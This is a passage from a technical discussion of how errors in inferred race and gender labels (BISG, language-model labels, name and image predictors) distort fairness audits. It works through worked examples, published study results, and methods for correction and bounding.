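BISG's errors depend on the neighbourhood, which is one reason they distort audits. In the January paper, BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas and over 65% in its richest, while Gemini's error rate showed no statistically significant link with income. The October paper's results, which are specifically for minority voters labelled white, support a more cautious conclusion. For Black voters, the link between this error and local income was about half as strong with Gemini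 as with BISG in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but no weaker in Florida.

Dasanaike then estimated gaps between white voters and each of the other three groups in Florida and North Carolina, and compared them with the gaps from self-reported race. The three outcomes were voting regularly, living in an area with above-median income, and being registered as a Democrat. The first two depend strongly on where people live.

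On the two geographic outcomes, BISG understated the gaps, and Gemini's hard labels came closest to the truth, with an average error of 2.1 percentage points. BIRDiE, which treats surname as an instrument for race, overstated the gaps. Dasanaike ran it without geography in the outcome model, which assumes that address is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race. That cannot be true for an outcome such as living in a rich area. BIRDiE can also compare people within areas, so this result is evidence against the chosen specification more than against the method.

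For party registration, however, BIRDiE was more accurate than the language model. Gemini's average error rose to 10.8 points, although the same labels had worked well for turnout and income. Part of the reason is probably that mislabelling shrinks a gap between groups in proportion to its size, and Black and white voters differ far more in party registration than in most outcomes.

Among language models, better labels did go with better estimates. The next table compares six of them on the geographic outcomes.

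| Model | Accuracy in Florida | Accuracy in North Carolina | Average error in geographic gaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% | 83.5% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 80.5% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 76.6% | 80.0% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.9% | 78.3% | 2.9 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 74.0% | 76.8% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.5% | 74.1% | 3.8 |

The models rank in a consistent order, but the choice among them matters little, since the first and last differ by about 11 points in accuracy and less than 2 points in error. How an auditor uses the predictions can matter more. Dasanaike trained a small classifier on Gemini's labels to produce probabilities, which were well calibrated. Their expected calibration error, the average distance between the stated probability and the share of correct predictions, was 0.03 in Florida, compared with 0.10 for BISG. Yet weighting people by these probabilities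 gave average errors of 6.6 points on the geographic gaps and 24.5 points on party registration, far worse than Gemini's hard labels. Even with well-calibrated probabilities, weighting assumes that people with the same name have the same outcomes whatever their race. BIRDiE estimated the party gap more accurately than any other method tested when Dasanaike gave it the probabilities of a similar classifier that used names alone.

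Extra information in the prompt can make an audit less reliable even when it makes the labels more accurate. In a test on 300 Florida voters in the January paper, adding party registration raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%. That is only six more people, but an improvement is plausible because party and race are correlated. An auditor studying party differences could not safely use those labels, because the model would be more likely to label a Democrat Black, and its errors would then depend on party, the outcome being studied. The same problem would arise if a lending auditor included the loan decision in the prompt.

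### When a model declines to answer

Language models can refuse to state a person's race, depending on small differences in the prompt's wording. When Dasanaike gave GPT-4o the names of 2,000 Florida voters and simply asked for their race, it returned no usable category for 1,842 of them. The standard prompt, which lists the permitted categories and gives the model the role of an expert in names, produced a usable answer every time.

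Missing labels can distort the racial makeup of a sample as well as shrink it. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 white and 1,000 Black loan applicants. A language model correctly labels all the white applicants and the 500 Black applicants who have distinctive first names, but answers "Unknown" for the other 500. Its accuracy among labelled applicants is 100%, but only a third of them are Black, compared with half of all applicants.

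The measured approval gap can still be correct. If the lender approves half of the labelled Black applicants and half of the unlabelled ones, the audit measures the true gap of 10 points. But if it approves 40% of the labelled half and 60% of the rest, selection bias makes the audit measure 20 points. Refusal rates that differ between groups distort the groups' measured sizes. They also distort the gap when, within a group, people without labels have different outcomes from those with labels. Accuracy among labelled people can't be used to detect either problem, because it excludes everyone else.

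*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026), published in November, tested tools that infer race from names on 19,998 North Carolina voters, 17,998 of whom had reported one of the four main racial categories. The prompt for language models allowed the answer "Unknown". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label to only 50.5% of the 17,998, and 89.3% of those labels were correct, the highest accuracy of any tool in the test. It left 67.5% of white and 75.0% of Black voters unlabelled, but only 18.2% of Hispanic and 29.4% of Asian voters. About two fifths of the missing labels were refusals, and most of the rest were "Unknown".

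Haiku correctly labelled 45.1% of all voters, including those it left unlabelled in the total, and only 16.8% of Black voters. Pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, labels everyone and was right for 78.5%. Haiku was more accurate on the voters it did label only because they were easier cases. On the voters both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right for 90.0% and Haiku for 89.3%. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the half of pyethnicity's predictions that were most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

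The effect on measured gaps was largest for age. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels gave a difference of 10.3 years. Because the true race of every voter was known, the error could be split exactly:

measured gap − true gap = (measured gap − true gap among labelled voters) + (true gap among labelled voters − true gap)

The first bracket is the effect of wrong labels and the second is the effect of selection. Among the voters whom Haiku labelled, the true age gap was 8.7 years, so selection accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error. Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so the ones it did label were younger than average. This may be because distinctive first names are more common among younger people, but the study could not test that explanation.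 Correcting the group sizes would not remove the error, because the error arises within the groups.

Auditors can prompt the model to label more people or fill in the missing labels with another tool, but both methods can introduce errors. In a trial on 200 voters, a prompt that described the work as aggregate research raised the share of voters Haiku labelled from 50% to 82%, but lowered its accuracy among labelled voters from 80% to 61%. Adding pyethnicity's labels reduced the error in the age gap to 0.1 years, but raised the error in the Democratic registration gap from 19.1 to 26.2 percentage points because pyethnicity mislabelled some voters.

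### Ranking predictors by accuracy and by the gap they give

The same study also allows us to compare several kinds of predictors on one set of voters. In truth, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered as Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. The table shows how far the estimates from each tool's hard labels were from this gap. In the last column, a plus sign means the tool overstated the age gap.

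| Tool | Correct among labelled voters | Party gap understated by (points) | Error in age gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.3% | 19.1 | +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 27.1 | +1.4 |
| pyethnicity | 78.5% | 25.7 | −0.5 |
| BISG with census tract | 74.1% | 24.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 34.4 | +0.5 |
| BISG with county | 70.7% | 29.8 | −2.6 |
| Census surname list only | 63.5% | 33.4 | −3.1 |

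A tool's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it estimates these gaps. The most accurate tool gave the best estimate of one gap and the worst of the other. BISG with census tracts came closer to the party gap than Gemini 2.5 Flash and pyethnicity, although those two were right about a larger share of the voters they labelled. Qwen, a small model that runs on a laptop, was 10 points more accurate than the surname list but understated the party gap slightly more.

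The choice of estimator made a larger difference than the choice of tool. When Pipal and colleagues gave BIRDiE probabilities from the surname list alone, the least accurate predictor in the table, it overstated the party gap by only 2.9 points. With county and tract probabilities, the errors were 1.2 and 2.0 points. These estimates assume that voters of one race are split among the parties in the same way across the state. When the researchers let the split vary by county, better predictions made BIRDiE more robust: the surname-only version understated the gap by 9 to 12 points, while the tract version was off by at most 2.3. An auditor without true labels can run several such versions, and a wide spread between their results is a sign that the estimates may be unreliable.

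The researchers also used each language model's answer to update the tract-based BISG probabilities. They treated refusals as evidence too, since Haiku refuses more often for some groups than for others. Individual accuracy rose from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but BIRDiE's estimates of the party gap did not improve. They were off by 3.4 to 5.4 points, compared with 2.0 before, although this difference could be due to chance. The likely cause is that BISG and the language model both use the surname, but the update treats them as independent, which makes the combined probabilities too confident. BIRDiE depends on these probabilities, which can get worse even when the predicted group is correct more often.

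### Calibrated probabilities from lists of names

Language models most readily supply hard labels, which are a weak basis even for counting groups. When Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's voters, averaging BISG's probabilities instead of using hard labels cut the mean error across five racial categories from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0. Their method, list-powered BISG, uses a language model to get probabilities without asking it to classify anyone. The model only writes lists of names, which the method combines with local population figures.

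The first step is to generate the lists. For Florida, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash for surnames typical of each racial group, with separate prompts for different origins, such as Chinese, Indian, or Vietnamese and Filipino within the Asian group. They ran each prompt six times, asking for 300 surnames each time, and kept the 1,000 most frequent surnames per group.

The second step extends the lists to names that are not on them. A text-embedding model turns each surname into a vector, a long row of numbers, so that similar names have similar vectors. A neural network then learns to predict from the vector whether a name is on a given list. If Hernandez is on the Hispanic list and Fernandez is not, Fernandez still gets a high score for that list because the two names have similar vectors.

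These scores don't account for how large each group is, so they are not race probabilities. For example, Lee is on the model's Asian list, so it and similar names score high for that group, but most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black. List-powered BISG therefore uses the scores only to group surnames with similar scores into clusters, of which there were several thousand in the Florida test.

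The third step finds out how common each cluster is within each racial group, by comparing areas with different populations. For cluster b and area g,

P(b | g) = Σ P(b | r) · P(r | g)

The left side is the share of people in the area whose surname falls in the cluster, which the auditor can count. P(r | g) is the share of the area's residents who belong to group r, which the census publishes. Only P(b | r), the share of group r with a surname in the cluster, is unknown.

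Take a simplified case with two groups. One area is 60% Black and 40% white, and 3.2% of its residents have a surname from the cluster. Another is 20% Black and 80% white, and the figure is 1.6%. If x is the cluster's share among Black residents and y its share among white residents, then

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.032

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.016

The solution is x = 0.048 and y = 0.008, so these surnames are six times as common among Black residents. With many areas, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so the method estimates the unknowns by regression.

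The last step applies Bayes' rule, as in ordinary BISG. In the first area, a person with a surname from the cluster is Black with probability 0.6 × 0.048 / 0.032 = 0.9. In the second, the probability is 0.2 × 0.048 / 0.016 = 0.6.

The calculation requires that, within a racial group, the cluster is equally common everywhere. This is weaker than BISG's assumption about individual surnames. Hispanic residents may have mostly Mexican surnames in one county and mostly Cuban ones in another, as long as the cluster includes enough of both to cover the same share of Hispanic residents in each county. Mistakes in the model's lists distort the result less than mistakes in its labels would. If the lists were random, the clusters would carry no information about race, and the result would be the racial make-up of the area.

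In tests on one million voters from each of Florida and North Carolina, the list-powered probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of standard BISG. For Black voters, the calibration error with either method was at most about 0.02 in Florida and about 0.03 in North Carolina. Standard BISG was better at distinguishing Black voters, and Asian voters, from everyone else. Chasalow and colleagues also used both sets of probabilities in BIRDiE to estimate the Democratic share of each group by county. For Black voters, the root mean squared error was 0.4 points larger with the list-powered version in Florida and 1.0 point smaller in North Carolina. For Asian voters, it was 0.7 points larger in Florida and 1.6 points larger in North Carolina.

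The results for Asian voters are weak because the model's list of Asian surnames is imprecise. Only 17% of Florida voters with a surname on the list are Asian, compared with 64% for a list of the same length drawn from census tables. An auditor could have estimated the list's precision without knowing any individual's race, by comparing the share of residents in each census tract who have a listed surname with the tract's racial make-up. That estimate was also 17%.

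## Attribute predictors of equal accuracy that give different audit results

In the test by Pipal and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and pyethnicity were almost equally accurate, yet one overstated the age gap between white and Black voters and the other understated it. Accuracy measures how many people a predictor puts in the wrong group, but an audit's result also depends on what decisions those people received.

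### The 10,000-person example with other errors

In the 10,000-person example, 3,000 of the 5,000 people in group a and 2,000 of the 5,000 in group b get positive decisions, so the true gap is 0.20. The attribute predictor assigns 1,000 people from each group to the wrong group. These numbers are the same throughout the table, and only which people are wrongly assigned changes.

| Misplaced people with positive decisions | Rate in inferred a | Rate in inferred b | Measured gap |
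|---|---|---|---|
| 600 from a, 400 from b (outcome-independent) | (2,400 + 400) / 5,000 = 0.56 | (1,600 + 600) / 5,000 = 0.44 | 0.12 |
| None from a, 1,000 from b | (3,000 + 1,000) / 5,000 = 0.80 | (1,000 + 0) / 5,000 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 from a, none from b | (2,000 + 0) / 5,000 = 0.40 | (2,000 + 1,000) / 5,000 = 0.60 | −0.20 |

With the errors in the middle row, the measured gap is three times the true gap, and with those in the bottom row, the classifier appears to favour group b. The predictor's confusion matrix is the same in all three rows, so an auditor who knows it perfectly still can't tell which row applies. Dividing by 0.6 corrects the measured gap when errors are independent of the outcome, but in these two rows it would turn 0.60 into 1.00 and −0.20 into −0.33.

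If q(a) and q(b) are the shares of misplaced people from each group who had positive decisions, then in this example

measured gap = 0.20 − 0.4 · [q(a) − q(b)]

The audit is exact when the misplaced people from both groups received positive decisions at the same rate. A more accurate predictor reduces the possible error only slowly. At 90% accuracy the 0.4 becomes 0.2, and the measured gap can still be anything from zero to 0.40. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn that errors in AI-generated labels in general can substantially bias an analysis, even above 90% accuracy, if they correlate with the other variables in it.

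### Why unequal errors can be better

*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) studies a common arrangement in which one team trains an attribute predictor on records with group labels, and another team uses that predictor to audit its own classifier on records with outcomes. Nobody has both the group and the outcome for the same people. The paper proves that no estimate of the gap between groups is reliable here without further assumptions, because two populations can look identical to both teams while the true gap is zero in one and 100 percentage points in the other.

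The assumption it adds is that the predictor's label and the classifier's decision are independent among people with the same true group and outcome. For the equal opportunity gap among borrowers, let g(a) and g(b) be the shares of repayers in each true group whom the predictor misplaces. Let n(a) and n(b) be the numbers of repayers in the true groups, and N(a) and N(b) the numbers in the inferred groups. The size of the measured gap is then the size of the true gap multiplied by

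|1 − g(a) − g(b)| · n(a) · n(b) / [N(a) · N(b)]

This is the attenuation rule again, now written with error rates by true group.

The formula does not support aiming for the highest accuracy or for equal accuracy in both groups, though a developer would naturally aim for one or the other. Suppose all 10,000 people in the example would repay, and the predictor makes 2,000 errors that are independent of the outcome.

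| Misplaced people | Wrongly placed in inferred a | Wrongly placed in inferred b | Factor | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from each group | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| 500 from a, 1,500 from b | 1,500 of 6,000 (25%) | 500 of 4,000 (12.5%) | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| None from a, 2,000 from b | 2,000 of 7,000 (28.6%) | None of 3,000 | 0.714 | 0.143 |

When all the errors fall on group b, inferred group b contains only true members, and its rate of positive decisions is exactly right. The 2,000 misplaced people are all in inferred group a, but that group now has 7,000 members, which reduces their effect on its rate. When the two groups have equal errors, both rates are wrong.

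Awasthi and colleagues prove that when the groups have equally many repayers, the most unequal split is always the best one for a given number of errors. In that case the factor simplifies to

|1 − g(a) − g(b)| / (1 − [g(a) − g(b)]²)

For a given number of errors, the numerator is constant and the denominator shrinks as the two error rates move apart, so the factor rises. A less accurate predictor can therefore give a better audit. A predictor that misplaces 3,000 members of b and none of a is 70% accurate, but its factor is 0.625, compared with 0.60 for the predictor that is 80% accurate in both groups.

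If the groups differ in size, the factor also depends on which group's members are misclassified. Suppose there are 9,000 repayers in group a and 1,000 in group b, and the predictor makes 500 errors. The factor is 0.95 if all the errors are in the minority, but only about 0.67 if they are all in the majority or affect 5% of each group, because about a third of the inferred minority then belongs to the majority. An auditor is therefore better off with a predictor that misses half the minority than with one that wrongly adds a few percent of the majority to it.

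The easy way to get such a predictor is to assign people to the minority only when their predicted probability of belonging to it is high. That can make the predictor's errors correlate with the decisions, as in Chen and colleagues' mortgage data, and the theorem then no longer applies. It also makes the inferred minority group smaller, so the estimate is noisier. The theorem is more useful for showing why predictors shouldn't be chosen by accuracy than for building them.

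### Seven predictors of gender

The paper also constructs a case in which the most accurate predictor gives the worst possible audit. In a lending version of this case, 600 people apply for a loan, and the classifier approves everyone with a full-time job. Of the 400 who would repay, 200 belong to group a and 200 to group b, and 100 in each group have full-time jobs. The true positive rate is therefore 50% for both groups, and the equal opportunity gap is zero. Of the 200 who would not repay, the 100 members of a all have full-time jobs and the 100 members of b do not.

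If the attribute predictor uses only whether a person has a full-time job, it is most accurate when it labels people with full-time jobs a and everyone else b. These labels are correct for 400 of the 600 people, but they match the classifier's decisions exactly. Every repayer in inferred group a gets a loan and no repayer in inferred group b does, so the audit measures a gap of 100 percentage points, whereas assigning each person's group by coin toss would have given the correct gap.

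The researchers then compared seven predictors on the Adult data set, a standard collection of US census records. The audited classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the predictors inferred gender from the other fields, such as occupation and marital status. The true equal opportunity gap between women and men was 0.1149.

| Predictor of gender | Accuracy | Estimated gap | Difference from true gap |
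|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46% | 0.1243 | +8% |
| Logistic regression, all fields | 84.29% | 0.1450 | +26% |
| Support vector machine | 83.80% | 0.2045 | +78% |
| Logistic regression, five fields | 83.43% | 0.1352 | +18% |
| Logistic regression, four fields | 83.43% | 0.1454 | +27% |
| Neural network | 83.35% | 0.1025 | −11% |
| Logistic regression, three fields | 82.68% | 0.1200 | +4% |

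The predictors differ in accuracy by less than two points, but the largest audit estimate is twice the smallest. The least accurate predictor gave the estimate closest to the true value. Each predictor has only one estimate, with no margin of error, so the order of estimates that are close together may be due to chance.

Six of the seven estimates are too high. Apart from sampling error, this cannot happen if the errors are independent of the decisions. A likely reason is that one field records whether a person is a husband or a wife, which makes gender easy to infer for married people, so most of the errors are among unmarried people. Married people also tend to have higher incomes in these data, so the income classifier probably classifies people whose gender is hard to infer differently from the rest.

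### Shared text, shared images and shared causes

Independence is plausible when the predictor and the classifier use unrelated information. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* gives the example of inferring gender from height while judging job applicants by their grades. Another of its examples, inferring race from surnames while judging creditworthiness by income, is weaker because surnames and incomes can both vary with national origin within a racial category.

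When both programs read the same text, the predictor's errors and the classifier's decisions are usually dependent. Suppose a comment filter removes posts that contain certain slang, and the race predictor takes the same slang as a sign that the author is Black. White authors who use the slang are labeled Black and have their posts removed, while Black authors who avoid it are labeled white and keep theirs. The mislabeled authors in each group therefore receive the decisions typical of the other group, as in the row of the 10,000-person example where the gap grew to 0.60.

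Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, avoided this problem in a collection of tweets for testing hate speech classifiers. They inferred users' age, race and gender from profile photos rather than from the tweets. In their English data, a racial slur and a sexist slur were more typical of white users than of others, whereas earlier work that inferred race from the tweets themselves had associated both with Black users. They see this reversal as support for inferring attributes separately from the text. It is suggestive at most, since they compared white users with everyone else and used different tweets. They also checked the photo labels only roughly, finding that the labels agreed with crowd workers' judgements of race for 90% of 50 English-language users.

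Huang and colleagues defend imperfect labels by arguing that a classifier that performs differently across inferred groups is biased with respect to some grouping, even if that grouping doesn't quite match race or gender. This is reasonable for groups inferred from photos. But if the attribute predictor infers the groups from the same text the classifier classifies, a difference in performance between them may only mean that the predictor and the classifier respond to the same words.

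Images raise the same difficulty. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested IBM's Watson gender classifier and found that 29 of the 33 darker-skinned women it misclassified had short hair. Its accuracy was 75% for darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% for those with long hair. Any audited classifier that also responds to hair will therefore treat the misclassified women differently from other women.

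*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) identifies hairstyle as a main cause of lower accuracy for women in both face recognition and gender classification. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu and Albiero (2021) found that face recognition more often failed to match a person's images with each other when a gender classifier had misclassified some of them. But the misclassified images were less likely to be falsely matched with someone else's.

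These links can hide a gap as well as exaggerate it. If face recognition fails most often on the women whom the predictor labels as men, the audit counts those failures in the men's group. The measured gap in failed matches then shrinks by more than the attenuation rule predicts, and could reverse. The same mislabelling would distort the rate of false matches on these images differently.

Giving the two programs separate inputs helps but doesn't guarantee independence. Dasanaike found that Hispanic voters with white-sounding names tend to live in wealthier neighbourhoods. A predictor that doesn't use addresses will still mislabel wealthier Hispanic voters more often, and this will affect an audit of any decision that depends on wealth.

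A correction that adjusts results by inferred group also creates the dependence. For example, in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's predictions this way, and the original gap between the true groups remained.

### What a small sample of true labels can repair

An auditor who has true labels for some people can measure how much the errors in the inferred labels depend on the decisions. Within each true group and outcome, *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* compares how often an inferred label and a decision occur together with how often they would if they were independent. It uses the largest difference as its measure of dependence. In the 10,000-person example, the dependence is 0.12 when the measured gap is 0.60 and 0.08 when the gap is −0.20. Even a dependence of 0.017 could move the measured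 gap in that example by almost 0.07.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, give an exact formula for audits that use a regression on group probabilities. If p is a person's probability of belonging to group a, then

regression gap − true gap = E[Cov(Ŷ, p | A)] / Var(p)

The covariance is positive if, within a true group, people who look more like members of a get more positive decisions. In the lending example where only the neighbourhood affected approval, the right-hand side is 0.042 / 0.04 = 1.05, or 105 points, which is why the estimate was an impossible 125 points when the true gap was 20. A small labelled sample can show whether the covariance is positive or negative, which under further conditions gives a guaranteed range for the true gap.

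If the errors are nearly independent, a few true labels can make the estimated gap more accurate. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on 2,883 English and German footballers from the video game FIFA 20. The classifier predicted from age and playing ability whether a player earned more than the median wage, and the attribute predictor inferred nationality from the name, with 75% accuracy. The measured dependence was 0.017, and the true gap averaged 0.14. Estimating the gap from the inferred labels without correction gave an average error of 0.083. Measuring it directly on 100 players with known nationality was no better, at 0.084. Using the same 100 players to estimate the attenuation factor, then dividing the uncorrected estimate by it, reduced the error to 0.054.

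On the Adult data, where the errors clearly depend on the decisions, this correction made the estimate less accurate, though still more accurate than direct measurement on the small sample. This is to be expected if the uncorrected estimate was already too high, as it was for most predictors in the table, because dividing by a factor below one raises it further.

The paper also derives a formula that doesn't require independence. The auditor must then know the predictor's error rates among people with positive decisions as well as overall. Take the case with a measured gap of 0.60. Among people with positive decisions, the predictor misplaces nobody from a and half of b, and it finds 4,000 members of a and 1,000 of b. If P(a) and P(b) are the true numbers,

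P(a) + 0.5 · P(b) = 4,000

0.5 · P(b) = 1,000

The solution is P(a) = 3,000 and P(b) = 2,000. The same method, applied with the overall error rate of 20%, gives group sizes of 5,000 each, and the gap is again 0.20. The drawback is that the auditor has to estimate more error rates from the same few labels.

Awasthi and colleagues propose saving labels by labeling the people about whom the predictor is least certain. On the Adult data, this gave an accurate estimate with far fewer labels than choosing people at random, but they offer no guarantee that it works elsewhere. The method rarely checks people about whom the predictor is confident but wrong, such as a white author who writes in a dialect it associates with Black authors.

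Random sampling is safer. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which uses inferred labels for everyone and corrects them with the errors found in a labelled sample. The method makes no assumption about how those errors arise, but the researcher must choose whom to label, and everyone must have a known, nonzero probability of being chosen. In the 10,000-person example, true labels for 500 randomly chosen people would on their own measure the gap to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to rule out both 0.60 and −0.20.

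A voluntary survey doesn't meet this requirement, because people decide whether to answer. If rejected applicants are less willing to state their race, and this reluctance is stronger in one group than in the other, the relationship between group and decision in the labelled sample will differ from the one among all applicants.

Egami and Shin propose a method for cases with no true labels. It combines at least three predictors and assumes that their errors are unrelated among people with the same true label and similar observed features, such as the content of a text. With more than three predictors, an auditor can partly test this assumption. It looks doubtful for predictors that use names, because some names mislead all of them. On the voters whom pyethnicity mislabelled, the three language models tested by Pipal and colleagues were right about only 11% to 21% of those they labelled.

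## Bounds on true unfairness when only inferred attributes are observed

A few hundred people with known groups and known decisions can be enough to correct an audit, but many auditors cannot get even that. A lender, for example, may know its decisions but not its applicants' race, and census data on race cannot be matched to individual applicants. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that such data generally do not determine the true gap, however many records there are. The data alone do determine a range that must contain the gap, but to get a single number, an auditor has to assume something about how race relates to the decisions.

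### Several gaps that fit the same data

Suppose Northside and Southside have 1,000 loan applicants each. The lender knows how many it approved:

| Lender's records | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Northside | 1,000 | 600 |
| Southside | 1,000 | 400 |

A census table gives the groups:

| Census | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Northside | 700 | 300 |
| Southside | 300 | 700 |

Neither table shows how many members of group a got a loan. In Northside, at most 300 of the 600 approved applicants can belong to b, so between 300 and 600 belong to a. In Southside, between 0 and 300 approved applicants belong to a. Every combination within these limits fits both tables.

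| Approved in Northside (a / b) | Approved in Southside (a / b) | Gap in approval rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 / 300 | 0 / 400 | −40 |
| 400 / 200 | 100 / 300 | 0 |
| 420 / 180 | 120 / 280 | 8 |
| 525 / 75 | 225 / 175 | 50 |
| 600 / 0 | 300 / 100 | 80 |

Weighting by group probabilities gives the 8 points in the third row, regression on the probabilities gives the 50 points in the fourth row, and hard labels give 20 points. The two tables are not enough to determine which estimate is right, or whether the lender favours group b.

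The limits in each neighbourhood follow from a general rule, the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities. If Z is the information that both datasets contain, such as surname and address, then

max{0, P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) + P(A = a | Z) − 1} ≤ P(A = a, Ŷ = 1 | Z) ≤ min{P(Ŷ = 1 | Z), P(A = a | Z)}

Taking the lower limit for every value of Z gives the smallest possible gap, and taking the upper limit gives the largest. Kallus and colleagues prove that every gap in between is also possible, so nobody can narrow the range without more data or an assumption. They derive similar ranges for true positive rates, where the number of repayers in each group is also unknown.

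The range shrinks when Z predicts the group better. If Northside had 950 members of a and 50 of b, and Southside the reverse, the same approvals would allow only gaps from 10 to 30 points, and the auditor could be sure that the lender approves members of a more often. The range also shrinks when Z predicts the decision better. With the original 700–300 split of residents, but 950 approvals in Northside and 50 in Southside, the range is 30 to 50 points.

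The gap is fully determined only if, for practically every value of Z, either the group or the decision is certain. For example, the decision is certain when Z includes every input to a lending algorithm.

### Ranges for mortgages and drug doses

Kallus and colleagues computed such ranges for 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, by white, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They inferred race from county, income or both, without surnames. Using both gave ranges barely narrower than using county alone. Every range contained the true gap but also zero, so none could show whether a gap existed.

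The researchers then added the assumption that race and approval are related in similar ways at similar incomes, and made it as strong as the data allowed. With this assumption, the range based on income showed that lenders approved white applicants at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate. The range still did not determine the size of that gap, or whether white or Asian applicants had the higher approval rate.

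A test on medical data gave clearer results. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Using 4,891 patients with known correct doses, the researchers fitted a formula that recommends a high or a low dose. They asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one, and inferred race from genetic variants and current medications. With genetic data alone, the whole range of possible gaps between Asian patients and others lay on one side of zero, which showed that the rate was lower for Asian patients. Adding medications also showed that the rate was higher for Black patients than for the rest. In both cases, it remained unclear whether the rate was higher for white or Black patients.

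These genetic variants are unusually informative because they help predict both race and the correct dose. Lenders have nothing comparable.

The range does not account for sampling error, so Kallus and colleagues also give confidence intervals for its two ends. In the mortgage data, these were only slightly wider than the range itself. Such intervals matter to law enforcement. The United States and Meta agreed to use a form of BISG to measure discrimination in the delivery of housing advertisements. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) lists such confidence bounds among the technical problems for investigators.

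### Trying out every population that fits

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, start from the same problem but list the possible populations one by one. In their example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupation, and a census table gives occupation and ethnicity. If each variable has two values, the population has eight cells. Given the two tables, the values of two cells determine the other six. The method tries 100 values for each of the two, computes the gap for each of the 10,000 combinations, and reports the smallest, largest and average gap.

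In a test on 25,000 simulated cases, the range contained the true demographic parity gap every time. In many of these cases, the bank's data and the census disagreed about how common each occupation was, and the range is not guaranteed to contain the true gap when they disagree. The ranges were wide, at 57 percentage points on average.

The average over all possible populations was almost unbiased, with a mean error of −0.2 points. But the standard deviation of the error was 15 points, so a single audit could easily be far off. The simulation also favours averaging because it drew the true populations at random. In a real population, the link between savings and ethnicity may consistently run in one direction, which would bias the average.

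Even a wide range can be enough to tell whether a disparity crosses a regulatory threshold. US employment regulators treat a group's rate of favourable decisions as a possible sign of discrimination if it is less than 0.8 times another group's. In a test on the Adult census data, with marital status as the shared variable, every possible ratio between women's and men's rates was below 0.8.

The researchers also computed a single ratio using the assumption behind weighting. It was off by less than 0.001 in data on reoffending, 0.047 in the Adult data and 0.178 in German credit data. An auditor with only the two separate tables could not have known how large the error was.

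Listing populations becomes impossible with more variables, because a grid for five variables instead of three can have 10³⁶ combinations. Kallus and colleagues avoid the grid by using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the ends of the range.

### A worst case from the predictor's error rate

Tables by surname or county don't help when the shared data are images such as X-rays, because each image is unique. The method in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) needs only the attribute predictor's labels and error rates. As in the arrangement Awasthi and colleagues studied, one team trains the predictor and a second team, which has data on outcomes but not on group membership, applies it. The first team also reports how many people the predictor wrongly places in each group.

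For the equal opportunity gap in lending, let N(a) and N(b) be the numbers of repayers in the inferred groups, and T(a) and T(b) the numbers of those who get a loan. Let e(a) be the number of people wrongly placed in inferred group a, and e(b) the number wrongly placed in b. The second team does not know whether the misplaced people would repay, so it has to allow for the possibility that all of them would. The true groups then contain n(a) = N(a) − e(a) + e(b) and n(b) = N(b) + e(a) − e(b) repayers, and

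largest gap = [T(a) + e(b)] / n(a) − [T(b) − e(b)] / n(b)

smallest gap = [T(a) − e(a)] / n(a) − [T(b) + e(a)] / n(b)

The gap is largest if all the misplaced members of group a got loans and none of the misplaced members of group b did. It is smallest in the opposite case. The worst-case violation is whichever of these two gaps is further from zero. For equalized odds, the team repeats the calculation among people who would not repay.

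In the 10,000-person example, the predictor is 80% accurate and the measured gap is 0.12. If we again assume that everyone would repay, the largest possible true gap is 3,800 / 5,000 − 1,200 / 5,000 = 0.52, and the smallest is 1,800 / 5,000 − 3,200 / 5,000 = −0.28. If the errors were independent of the outcome, the true gap would be exactly 0.20.

The formulas assume that, among the repayers in each inferred group, the number who got a loan and the number who did not are each at least as large as the number of people wrongly placed in that group. The second team can check this assumption from its own data, which it cannot do for independence. The assumption can fail even when the attribute predictor is accurate. In a test on Californian census data, Bharti and colleagues could not bound the gap in false positive rates because the classifier made too few false positives.

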